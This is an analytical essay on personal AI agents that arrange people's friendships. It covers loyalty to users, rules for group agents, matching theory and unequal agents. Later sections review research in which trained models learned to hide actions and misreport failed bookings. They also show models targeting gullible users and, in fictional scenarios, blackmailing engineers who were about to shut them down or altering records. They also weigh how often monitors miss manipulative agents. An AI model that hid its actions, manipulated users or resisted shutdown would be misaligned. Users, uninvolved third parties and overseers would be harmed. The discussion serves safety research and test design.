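In the Agent Village, many personal agents negotiated with each other. Under that arrangement, Tom has an agent to look after his interests, so Nadia's agent mainly owes him honest dealing. Nobody represents Ruth, because even if she has an agent, it takes no part when the other two agents discuss whether Nadia and Tom should meet.

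### Simply taking the user's side

The simplest view is that Nadia's assistant should favour Nadia, as a good friend would. A friend who helps her write a difficult letter doesn't give the recipient's feelings the same weight as hers. *AI loyalty* (2020) argues that assistants should pursue their users' goals, not those of the companies that make them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the duty of trustees to developers, who must never put their own interests or a third party's above those of the person they serve.

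Users do need this protection. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes agents that recommend more expensive products to users they infer to be rich, even when a user has asked them not to. An assistant with general permission to balance everyone's interests would also have an excuse to favour advertisers. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that a developer who builds its own idea of harmlessness into an agent may also interfere with the agent's loyalty to its user.

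Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, has objected that a loyal assistant could obey the law and still violate social norms to get its user what she wants. *AI loyalty* replies that true loyalty includes the user's own values and manners. An assistant could learn from Nadia's decisions how much she cares about other people and act accordingly, within some fixed ethical limits. This is a good reply if Nadia is kind, since she would be horrified to learn what had happened to Ruth's messages, but if she isn't, only the fixed limits protect Ruth.

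The comparison with a friend is also weaker than it seems. People expect friends to take their side, but they don't admire a friend who hides someone else's letters. A human friend would probably have to face Ruth one day, too, and might hear her version of events.

A better way to set the limits is to ask what Nadia could rightly do herself. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues use this idea in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) to argue that websites should admit people's agents. Someone who acts for you with your permission only exercises rights you already have. By the same reasoning, Nadia's permission can't entitle her assistant to deceive Tom, because she has no right to deceive him herself.

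Ruth's case is harder because Nadia is free to ignore her. But Ruth can reasonably expect that if Nadia stops answering, Nadia has either decided to or let the friendship lapse. Nadia has done neither, because she can't see Ruth's messages. Ruth will draw conclusions about her from a silence Nadia doesn't know about.

Ruth also has nowhere to complain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined, but those people were rarely notified or given any way to challenge what an agent had done. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside an agreement an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents create two kinds, one from what they learn about a person and one from what they then do. Making the agent's owner or maker pay for the harm works only if someone can trace it to the agent,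 and Ruth has no reason to suspect that an agent was involved.

Nadia's assistant can spend all its effort on her and still tell other people the truth, so none of this requires it to be impartial. At least one developer seems to aim for something similar. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) includes a set of principles for Anthropic's model Claude that compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others.

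### An agent for the whole group

An agent that serves a group can't settle conflicts between its members by taking one person's side. Suppose Nadia, Tom and Ruth share an agent, and it is considering whether to bring Nadia and Tom together. It estimates that the new tie would be worth 5 to Nadia, 4 to Tom and −6 to Ruth, who would see much less of Nadia. The total is 5 + 4 − 6 = 3, so the group as a whole would gain, but Ruth would be worse off and nobody has asked her.

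| Rule | Does it allow the new tie? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | Yes | The total rises by 3 |
| Protect the worst off, if all three start equal | No | The lowest score falls by 6 |
| Protect the worst off, if Nadia starts far behind | Yes | The lowest score rises |
| Require consent from everyone affected | Only if Ruth agrees | She would lose 6 |
| Mutual acceptance | Yes | Nadia and Tom both gain, and nobody else has a say |

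Maximising the total counts Ruth's loss the same regardless of who bears it. If a similar choice came up every month, she could lose every time. The rule can also be too restrictive. If Ruth would lose 10 from the friendship, the total would be −1, and the agent would keep apart two people who want to be friends. Her loss would count the same whether it came from loneliness or jealousy, although most people would probably give jealousy less weight.

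Under a rule that protects the worst off, the verdict depends on how well people are doing overall, as well as on what they gain or lose. Say that Nadia, who is lonely in her new city, starts at 2, Tom at 10 and Ruth at 20. The new tie takes them to 7, 14 and 14. The lowest score rises from 2 to 7, so the rule allows the tie. If all three had started at 10, the same gains and losses would have lowered the lowest score to 4, and the rule would have forbidden it. An agent following this rule has to judge how well each person's life is going, which is much harder than predicting whether two people will get on.

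A rule requiring everyone's consent would protect Ruth completely, but it would give her a veto over Nadia's friendships. Tom's other friends would need a veto too, since they would also see less of him. Almost every new friendship takes some time away from somebody, so hardly anyone could make a new friend.

Mutual acceptance avoids this because only the two people who would meet have to agree. They seem like the right people to decide, but the agent can still take Ruth into account. If it asked her, it might learn that she mostly minds losing her Sunday phone calls with Nadia. Nadia could then see Tom on Thursdays and keep Sundays for Ruth, which might be worth 4 to Nadia, 3 to Tom and 0 to Ruth. The total would be 7 instead of 3, and nobody would lose. The agent could suggest this to Nadia and leave the choice to her.

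### Why people might mislead a group's agent

The agent in this example knew what the friendship was worth to everyone. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies how an agent could learn this. In an ordinary assistance game, an agent serves one person and learns her goals by watching what she does. She wants it to succeed, so she has good reason to show it what she really likes.

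In the version with several people, the agent watches all of them and estimates how much each would value every outcome. It then combines the estimates, perhaps by adding them up or by considering only whoever does worst, and picks the outcome with the best score. But each person wants the agent to pick their own favourite, and may be able to get it by misleading the agent.

Suppose the agent decides how many evenings a month the three friends should spend together by averaging what they seem to want. Ruth wants eight, Nadia four and Tom three, so the average is five. If Ruth acts as if she wants 17, the average becomes (17 + 4 + 3)/3 = 8, the number she wants. In a longer paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a person can calculate the best exaggeration against a widely used learning method in much the same way. The person multiplies the result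 they want by the number of people, then subtracts the total of what the others have shown.

The agent could prevent this by using the middle figure, four, instead of the average, because Ruth couldn't raise the middle figure by exaggerating. This works because the options are numbers in order, and each person likes a number less the further it is from their favourite. Choices about who should spend time with whom have no such order.

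No complete solution exists for preferences in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which shows that any rule giving everyone a best strategy whatever the others do must limit the agent to two outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random between rules of those kinds. The result holds when people care mainly about what the agent will do later, and little about what they do while it is watching. The agent's designers then can't count on people to be honest, though not everyone will necessarily lie.

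Gibbard's theorem has two exceptions, letting one person choose and voting between only two options. Both would be bad ways to run a country, but letting one person choose is less alarming in friendship, where Nadia and Tom each decide whether they want to see the other. The theorem is mainly a problem for an agent that tries to settle everyone's social life at once. A vote between two options is also safe from exaggeration, but Ruth would lose it by two to one.

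Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from actions that matter to the people who take them. Ruth can easily say she wants 17 evenings a month, but turning up to them will tire her. In an example with three voters and three options, a third of the possible preferences gave someone a reason to mislead. That share fell to a ninth when voters cared as much about the direct effects of their own choice as about the final result.

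This approach could be unfair to Ruth. She borrows money, so she may rarely buy a train ticket to visit Nadia, and an agent that judged affection by spending would underestimate how much she cares. Fickinger and colleagues raise a similar worry about voting systems in which people pay to show how strongly they feel.

Another way to get honest behaviour is to watch people without telling them. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from what people tweeted at it, and pranksters who knew this had it making racist comments within a day. People who don't know about an agent have no reason to perform for it, so its makers have a motive for secrecy even if they never intend to deceive anyone about a friendship. But those people also can't object to the agent or correct its mistakes.

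### Who gets to propose

Even if each introduction needs both people's agreement, the arranger can influence who benefits, as a small example from the mathematics of matching shows. Suppose A and B are newcomers to a town, X and Y are locals, and each newcomer needs one local to show them round.

| Person | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y |
| B | Y | X |
| X | B | A |
| Y | A | B |

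If A is paired with X and B with Y, the newcomers get their first choices and the locals get their second. X would rather have B, and Y would rather have A, but neither A nor B wants to switch. The pairing is therefore stable, meaning that no two people would both prefer each other to their current partners. The opposite pairing, A with Y and B with X, is also stable, but it gives the locals their first choices.

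The result depends on whose agents make the offers. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962) describes a procedure in which everyone on one side proposes to their favourite. Each person on the other side provisionally keeps the best offer so far and rejects the rest. Anyone rejected proposes to their next choice, and this continues until nobody has a new offer to make. If the newcomers' agents propose, A is matched with X and B with Y after one round. If the locals' agents propose, A is matched with Y and B with X instead.

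Gale and Shapley proved that their deferred acceptance procedure always produces a stable pairing, and that everyone on the proposing side does at least as well as in any other stable pairing. Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, explains that the other side gets its worst stable pairing. In one of Gale and Shapley's examples, with three people on each side, all the proposers get their first choice and all the others get their last. Everyone has still accepted their match, and no two people would both leave their partners for each other.

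The people who receive offers can sometimes get a better match by lying. Suppose the newcomers propose and X pretends that A is unacceptable. A then asks Y, who prefers A and drops B. B turns to X, who wanted B all along and accepts. Roth proved that no procedure that always gives a stable result can make honesty the best strategy for everyone.

Friendship is more complicated than this because Nadia can have more than one friend and people don't divide into two sides. Gale and Shapley show that when anyone can pair with anyone, there may be no stable arrangement. For example, four people might be pairing up as flatmates. The first likes the second best, the second likes the third best, the third likes the first best, and all three like the fourth least. Whoever is paired with the fourth can always persuade one of the other two to switch.

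The example also gives the arranger less power than a real agent has. A, B, X and Y all know about each other, whereas residents of the Agent Village heard about only 6% of their possible matches. An agent provider can decide both who proposes and which possible matches they know about.

Unanimous agreement can hide unequal treatment in other ways. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) analyses data from 2,234 people who played in groups of three. Each group had to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but the researchers labelled some as AI, and players didn't know how they appeared to the others.

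In groups with both labels, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. They were left out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered the human 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4 in their opening proposals. The gap remained when all three players agreed to a deal. It was also about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, which suggests that people could lose out just because they sent an agent. The players were strangers playing for small sums, and Tom may well be more generous to Nadia's agent because he knows her.

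### The power of standing in between

Sociologists use the term brokerage for the position of someone who connects people who would otherwise have little to do with each other. Burt's *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital* compares Robert and James, two people in an imaginary network who each have six strong ties and one weak one. James's contacts all belong to his own group, while Robert also has strong ties to two other groups. Almost half of the indirect connections in the network run through Robert, and far fewer through James.

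Robert hears about things earlier and from more sources. He also has what Burt calls a "disproportionate say in whose interests are served" when he brings people together. He can present himself differently to each side, and he can pass on information accurately, vaguely or in a distorted form. Nadia's assistant has the same opportunity when it tells Tom's agent about her.

In *Getting New Things Done*, Obstfeld distinguishes three things a broker can do: pass information along, bring people together, and profit from the distance or conflict between them. The same person can do all three. Someone who gives a dinner party brings some friends together and leaves out others who wouldn't fit in. Nadia's assistant would do much the same if it brought her closer to Tom and let her lose touch with Ruth.

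Bringing people together can also benefit the broker. Obstfeld surveyed employees designing a new car at a Detroit manufacturer and got 152 replies. According to AcaWiki's *Social networks, the tertius iungens orientation, and involvement in innovation*, those more inclined to connect their colleagues were more involved in the 73 innovations he studied. The survey can't show which caused which, but it is a reason not to assume that someone who makes introductions has nothing to gain.

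Human brokers can reach only so many people. Austen's Emma could meddle with a few couples in one village. Someone who knows 150 people could introduce 11,175 pairs of them, while a company with a million users could introduce about 500 billion. The company is also an intermediary between existing friends if they arrange their evenings through its agents. A slight preference in its software for one kind of friend over another would be invisible to each user, as LinkedIn's changes were to its members, but could affect very many friendships.

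Gossip normally helps keep brokers honest. Burt discusses the sociologist James Coleman's view that people can trust each other more in close-knit groups, where everyone hears about bad behaviour and can punish it. Burt adds that such groups are just as good at spreading distrust and ruining reputations. Still, if Emma tells Harriet one thing and the farmer another, they may eventually compare notes. Nadia and Tom could too, if they talked about how they met. Ruth probably has no friends in Nadia's new city who could tell her that Nadia misses her. Even a close-knit group of friends could not spot a pattern that shows up only across a million users.

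This power would be smaller if Nadia and Tom used agents from different companies, since Tom's agent could then check some of the information it gets from Nadia's. But Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, point out that whoever controls the systems that agents depend on, such as cloud services and software platforms, can still act as a gatekeeper. Even a loyal agent is of little use to Nadia if it can't reach Tom's calendar.

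### When some people have better agents

Sharp and colleagues distinguish three ways people's agents can be unequal. Some people have no agent, some have a worse one, and some have only one while others have many. The researchers expect these inequalities to affect social life as well as money, since people can have agents maintain their professional networks. Those who already have good connections could then increase their advantage.

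Some of the best evidence that a better agent helps its user comes from trading. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees had a short interview about what they wanted, then let agents buy and sell their belongings. The agents made 186 deals without checking with anyone. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market, and in two of them it secretly gave each person either a strong model or a weaker one.

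People with the strong model completed about two more deals on average than people with the weaker one, and the same item sold for $3.64 more when the strong model sold it, a large difference in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, a broken bicycle sold for $65 instead of $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

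Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Imas, Lee and Misra, found the opposite pattern. Participants wrote instructions for agents that haggled over a used car, and all had the same goal of getting as much money as possible. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents didn't know those characteristics. Better models made little difference.

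The two studies' results may differ because they asked people for different things. In the car experiment, participants wrote a whole strategy and could test it as often as they liked, so their skill had more chance to matter. Anthropic's interviews took less than ten minutes and mostly settled prices and tone. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and think it could become a new source of inequality. An agent's manners might also help, since *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that agents which expressed gratitude and asked questions were more likely to reach deals.

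No study seems to have measured whether better agents get people better friends. If they do, people with weaker agents would probably notice even less than Anthropic's employees did. A seller can compare prices, but Nadia can't compare the people she met with those a stronger agent would have found her. Ruth is even worse off if she has no agent and the people she knows let their agents run their social lives.

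Agents could also reduce some inequalities. Pattison and colleagues hope agents will give ordinary people the kind of help that only the rich can now afford, such as a personal assistant. Sharp and colleagues think agents could coach people and open up opportunities they wouldn't otherwise have. A shy newcomer might gain more from an agent's introductions than someone who already knows many people.

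Even if everyone had a cheap, capable agent, some competition for people's time would remain, because people have only so many evenings. One resident of the Agent Village already had more meeting requests than he could easily fit in. If every agent got better at asking, people like him would have to turn down more requests, and they would probably leave that to their agents too.

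## Would training produce such an agent, and would tests catch it?

An agent handles requests in whatever way its training rewarded, which may not be what its maker intended. Suppose the company behind Nadia's assistant wants it to be good for people. The company asks users to rate their week every Sunday and trains the assistant to raise the ratings. Nobody there has thought about friendships, but the training strengthens whatever the assistant does that tends to precede a high rating. That could be paying a bill on time, arranging an evening with Tom, or not showing Nadia Ruth's requests for money. The planner that raised cooperation in laboratory games found its matchmaking strategy in much the same way, without anyone specifying it.

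This could explain why an assistant would start rearranging users' relationships, but not why it would do so covertly. It would learn to hide its actions only if hiding them also raised the ratings.

### When secrecy pays

An invented example shows how easily training could produce such an agent. Suppose a meeting between Nadia and Tom is worth 10 points of reward to the assistant. Nadia goes with a probability of 0.6 if the assistant secretly books the meeting to look like chance, and 0.4 if it tells her what the meeting is for. On average, the secret booking earns 0.6 × 10 = 6 points and the open suggestion earns 0.4 × 10 = 4. Training will favour the secret booking, even if the assistant has no wish to deceive Nadia, unless openness is itself worth more than 2 points.

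Nadia could supply the missing 2 points if she gives higher ratings to an assistant that explains itself. The company could also add a bonus for disclosure, but it would have to check that Nadia understood what the assistant told her. If a line on a settings page earned a bonus of 2, the assistant could collect it and still get her to the event 60% of the time, for a total of 8.

The company might instead punish secrecy whenever a user discovers it. If Nadia finds out with probability *q*, and the assistant then loses *L* points, the secret booking earns 6 − *qL* points on average. Secrecy still earns the higher score whenever *qL* is below 2.

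| Penalty if Nadia finds out | Chance that she finds out | Secret booking earns | Open suggestion earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 25% | 3.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 10% | 5 | 4 |
| 30 | 10% | 3 | 4 |
| 30 | 5% | 4.5 | 4 |

A penalty of 10 works if Nadia discovers a quarter of the secret bookings, because openness then earns more. But punishing only what users catch also rewards the assistant for hiding better. If it cuts the chance of discovery to 10%, the secret booking earns 5 points and the open suggestion earns 4. The company then has to raise the penalty, which increases the reward for hiding. Cutting the chance of discovery by 10 percentage points is worth 1 point when the penalty is 10 and 3 points when it is 30. A heavy penalty is much safer if the chance of discovery depends on something the assistant can't influence, such as a record it can't edit.

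The example favours secrecy by assuming that every meeting is worth 10, even though secrecy adds only meetings that Nadia would have refused. If each of these is worth *v*, the secret booking earns 4 + 0.2*v* before any penalty. If Nadia has good reasons for refusing, *v* might be −5, and secrecy would earn only 3. Training would then favour openness even without a penalty, as long as the harm showed up in Nadia's ratings. Ruth's loneliness would not show up in the ratings, because nobody asks her how her week went.

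### Ratings from a person the agent has changed

An assistant can also raise Nadia's ratings by changing what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adds this possibility to the standard mathematical model of a learning agent. In the standard model, an agent's actions change the state of the world, and a fixed formula, the reward function, scores each step. In the adapted model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the agent's actions can also change.

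In one of their examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them, so he scores the first one −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he scores every later one +100. The total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three. A system that adds up Bob's scores as they come in should therefore convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

Bob currently wants never to see conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them, but if he did come to believe them, he would always want to see them. No way of behaving is best by both standards, and the mathematics doesn't settle which standard is right. The same numbers could also describe a change that most people would welcome. Nadia might likewise object today to losing touch with Ruth, but a year later sincerely rate her weeks more highly.

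One possible remedy is to limit how far ahead the agent plans. This helps with slow kinds of influence, since an agent that looks only a week ahead gains nothing from a friendship that takes a year to develop. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which the person can change once and can't change back. They prove that if the changed person would give higher scores in the long run than the unchanged person could, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always do better by making the change.

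But some influence brings an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces the user's trust later, so a recommender system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it, unlike one that plans further ahead. Hiding Ruth's requests for money could work the same way. It would make this week more pleasant, and only an agent that planned a year or two ahead would take account of Nadia losing an old friend.

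Carroll and colleagues also compared eight answers to the question of whose judgement an agent should try to satisfy. Each has a serious weakness. The table applies them to Nadia.

| What the agent tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Nadia's view at each moment | The agent gains by making her easier to please |
| Her view at the end | Anything goes if she approves of it afterwards |
| Her view at the start | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
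| The views she would have had without the agent | It can't help her improve on those views, and may still influence her badly |
| Her view at each moment, as long as her views develop as they would have without the agent | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her view of the next step only | The agent is less capable, and some influence pays at once |
| One set of views that someone has judged to be correct | Someone has to choose it |
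| Every view she might come to hold | Often only doing nothing will satisfy them all |

The last answer, the most cautious, allows the agent to act only if every version of Nadia would be at least as happy with its behaviour as with having no agent. An open suggestion of one evening with Tom might pass. Burying Ruth's messages would fail, because a Nadia who stayed close to Ruth would object. Ruth has no say under any of the eight answers, because only Nadia's judgement counts in the model.

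### Removing the reward for arranging

A company could try to make sure that its assistant gains nothing by changing Nadia's friendships, rather than decide which friendships she ought to have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to do this for what they call delicate parts of the world. Something is delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their examples include people's political beliefs and preferences, and friendships seem to fit well.

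The designers draw a diagram like those researchers use to look for incentives to manipulate, and find the paths to reward that run through the delicate part. They then train the agent as if its actions had no effect along those paths. In a simple example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point by the long route and 10 by the short one, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent could push them into a river.

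An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10 points. With the new method, the designers calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent does. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. It still responds to where the person is, so if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

Suppose the company treats all of Nadia's friendships as delicate, so it calculates the assistant's reward as if they had developed without interference. The 10 points for meeting Tom would disappear if they came from a new friendship. The assistant would then have no reason to book the event secretly, but it would also have no reason to suggest Tom openly.

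A narrower version might work better. The company could treat only Nadia's belief about the booking's purpose as delicate, and calculate the reward as if she knew that purpose. Her chance of going would then count as 0.4 whatever the assistant told her. The secret booking and the open suggestion would both earn 4 points, so even a tiny bonus for openness would make the open suggestion score higher.

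To do this, the company needs to know how likely Nadia would be to go if she knew. It could estimate this for a single booking by telling some users and not others. For effects that unfold over many steps, Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't provide the answer, but a simulation can. Designers also have to draw the right diagram, observe private things such as beliefs, and make a moral decision about what counts as delicate.

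The biggest limitation for protecting friendships is that an agent can damage them without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed but did not stop the change in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

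Friendships may be fragile in the same way. An assistant that isn't trying to separate Nadia from Ruth might still rank Ruth's chatty messages below urgent work messages, and the two women could lose touch as a result. Like the agent that takes the short way after an accident, the assistant might then fill Nadia's free evenings without trying to repair the friendship.

### What models learned from thumbs-up ratings

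Companies have good reasons to train on users' ratings, because ratings cost nothing to collect and satisfied customers keep coming back. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in almost every situation before the experiment.

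Bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to say that it had booked the trip. In another, a chatbot therapist learned to encourage users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, because they gave it a thumbs-up when it did.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users respond well to harmful encouragement. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The model learned to give them that encouragement and to give everyone else proper advice. An assistant trained this way might covertly rearrange the relationships of a few trusting or lonely users while being open with everyone the company was likely to check.

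Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting, the model being trained stopped lying about its success and started talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Training still rewarded manipulation that the filter failed to detect. Similarly, punishing only the secret bookings that Nadia discovers would reward better hiding.

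Ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

The finding closest to Nadia's case comes from private notes that Williams and colleagues let a trained model write before it answered. In them, the model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and it quite often showed a willingness to deceive users for their own supposed good. Yet the training had rewarded only thumbs-up ratings, and the researchers point out that the notes may not show what actually drove the model. So if Nadia's assistant wrote in its log that it hid Ruth's messages for Nadia's sake, that is weak evidence that this was the real reason.

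These experiments show what can happen when some users reward bad behaviour, as the researchers designed some of their simulated users to do. Real users may do so too, since Sharma and colleagues found that people gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or choices. The models were small, though larger ones with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern. A more important limitation is that the main experiments lasted only one or two steps. When the researchers tried up to ten, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. Nobody has shown that a model can learn from ratings to carry out a plan to rearrange someone's friendships over several months.

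### Teaching the reasons

If rewards can push an assistant towards secrecy, another kind of training might counteract that. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to correct serious misbehavior by Anthropic's models, which in fictional scenarios sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers measured how often a model misbehaved in three such scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

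| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | How often it did wrong |
|---|---|
| None of the additional training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |

Showing the model good behaviour helped only a little, but showing it the reasons as well helped much more. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked about as well as the best set of temptation examples, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in those conversations never had to resist a temptation itself. It also gave the best results on a broader test of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate of wrongdoing was 19% when the researchers didn't have a model rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement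 of how Claude should behave and why.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This is encouraging for Nadia, because a company could train her assistant to advise users who are tempted to meddle. For example, a user might want to bring two lonely friends together by falsely telling each that the other had asked after them. An assistant that learned to explain why the user should ask the friends instead might be less likely to try the same trick.

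This training might not be enough, for two reasons. First, Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward. If the Sunday ratings still made secrecy worth 6 points and openness 4, the reward would encourage what the lessons discouraged, and nobody knows which would have more effect on the model. Second, the scenarios involved acts that are plainly wrong, whereas a silent booking looks like a favour, and an assistant thinking hard about Nadia's happiness could decide to make one. The training would have to cover why people should have a say in their own friendships, as well as why their happiness matters.

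### What current tests measure

Most tests of whether AI can influence people measure persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

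AI moved people's views 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. None of the 275 human persuaders in these experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers.

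The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than coached debaters. This matters for open persuasion and suggests that an assistant could argue very effectively for Tom. But a silent booking contains no argument, so we can't infer much from a model's score on this test about whether it would make such a booking or how well the booking would work.

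*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the subject because the AI it tested had a hidden aim. The researchers tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The AI tried to steer people's views on public policy, investments or food supplements. Some versions had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others had only the hidden aim and an instruction not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

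Another model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear, false promises and making people doubt their own perceptions. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the AI was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden aim. But the two versions often changed people's beliefs and choices about equally, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health, so results in one area may not hold in another, including friendship, which wasn't tested.

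A count of manipulative tactics would also miss most of what Nadia's assistant might do. If it picked out a damaging fact about Ruth, that might count as maligning her, one of the eight tactics. But when it books an event without comment, buries a message or turns down an introduction, it says nothing to Nadia that anyone could search for such tactics. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one person at a time and only partly addressed the manipulation of groups.

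The company's safety rules have a similar gap. Google DeepMind (2026) uses these evaluations as a basis for testing its models and has set a warning level for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to severe harm. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse. But when an assistant quietly introduces Nadia to Tom, nobody is misusing it, and any harm is probably far from severe.

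Another approach is to have one AI watch another. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, produced conversations between simulated users and AI assistants, and instructed a fifth of the assistants to lead the user towards a bad decision. A second model then tried to identify those assistants from the conversations. When it had to answer yes or no, it missed 73% of them. When it scored each conversation for manipulation from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated a score of 2 or higher as suspicious, it missed 20%.

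One of the eight topics was social relationships, with questions such as whether to confront a close friend. Using yes-or-no answers, the model caught 35 of the 184 malicious assistants on this topic. Using scores, it caught 149, but false alarms among the 815 honest assistants rose from 4 to 19. Nearly one in five assistants in the test were malicious, and real assistants that meddle may be much rarer. If one in a thousand did, using scores to check 100,000 assistants would, at the same error rates, catch about 81 of the 100 that meddle and wrongly flag about 2,300 others, so only about 3% of the flags would be correct.

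Pi and colleagues also found that manipulation worked better and was harder to spot when the assistant could plan. With one extra exchange, simulated users accepted 36% of the harmful recommendations from assistants that planned, compared with 6% from those that didn't. An assistant with months of access to Nadia's calendar has far more room to plan. It also means to be kind, so a detector that looks for advice against the user's interests might find nothing wrong.

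### A test that would fit

No published test seems to give an agent a benevolent goal and measure what it does to people's relationships. Such a test could use a simulated town where language models play 100 residents, each with a history, some friendships and a few facts that never appear in their mail. For example, Ruth might have looked after Nadia through a bad year, but neither has written about it since. Nadia's assistant would have access to her mail, calendar and messages, and would be told to help her have a good life, with no mention of friends or secrecy.

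The researchers would run the simulated town many times from the same starting point, which they couldn't do with the real Nadia's life. In half the runs, they would replace the assistant with a simple program that shows messages in order of arrival and books only what Nadia asks for. They could then compare which ties formed and which faded, including ties between people the assistant doesn't serve.

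Suppose her friendship with Ruth survives in 80 of 100 runs with the simple program and in 55 of 100 with the assistant. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. To distinguish a smaller drop, such as 80% to 75%, from chance, the researchers would need more than 500 runs of each version.

A difference in people's relationships doesn't show that the assistant intended it or hid anything. To find out, researchers could change one detail at a time and see how the assistant responds.

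| Change to the town | What would suggest a hidden plan |
|---|---|
| Ruth stops borrowing money, but her messages are just as frequent and urgent | Her messages move up the inbox |
| Nadia becomes equally likely to accept open and unexplained invitations | The assistant starts to explain its bookings |
| Nadia starts to read the assistant's log | The entries become vaguer |

The second change comes from the invented example with Tom. If the assistant keeps quiet only when its silence leads Nadia to attend more events, it is probably doing so to increase her attendance, not because it forgot to explain.

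The simulated Nadia should also ask direct questions, such as why the assistant chose the quiz night, whether anyone has offered her an introduction, and whether Ruth has written. The researchers would compare the answers with the assistant's private notes and with a full record of what it did. The town's software should keep that record, because Anthropic has found agents altering records and mislabelling transcripts in simulated workplaces. A mismatch would be strong evidence of concealment. The notes may not give the assistant's real reason, though, so a match would be weaker evidence of honesty.

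Companies would have to keep the test out of their training data. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios like those in their test, the models did better on that test without a similar improvement on broader checks. If the test used quiz nights, an assistant could likewise learn to explain its decisions about those and still turn down introductions without telling the user.

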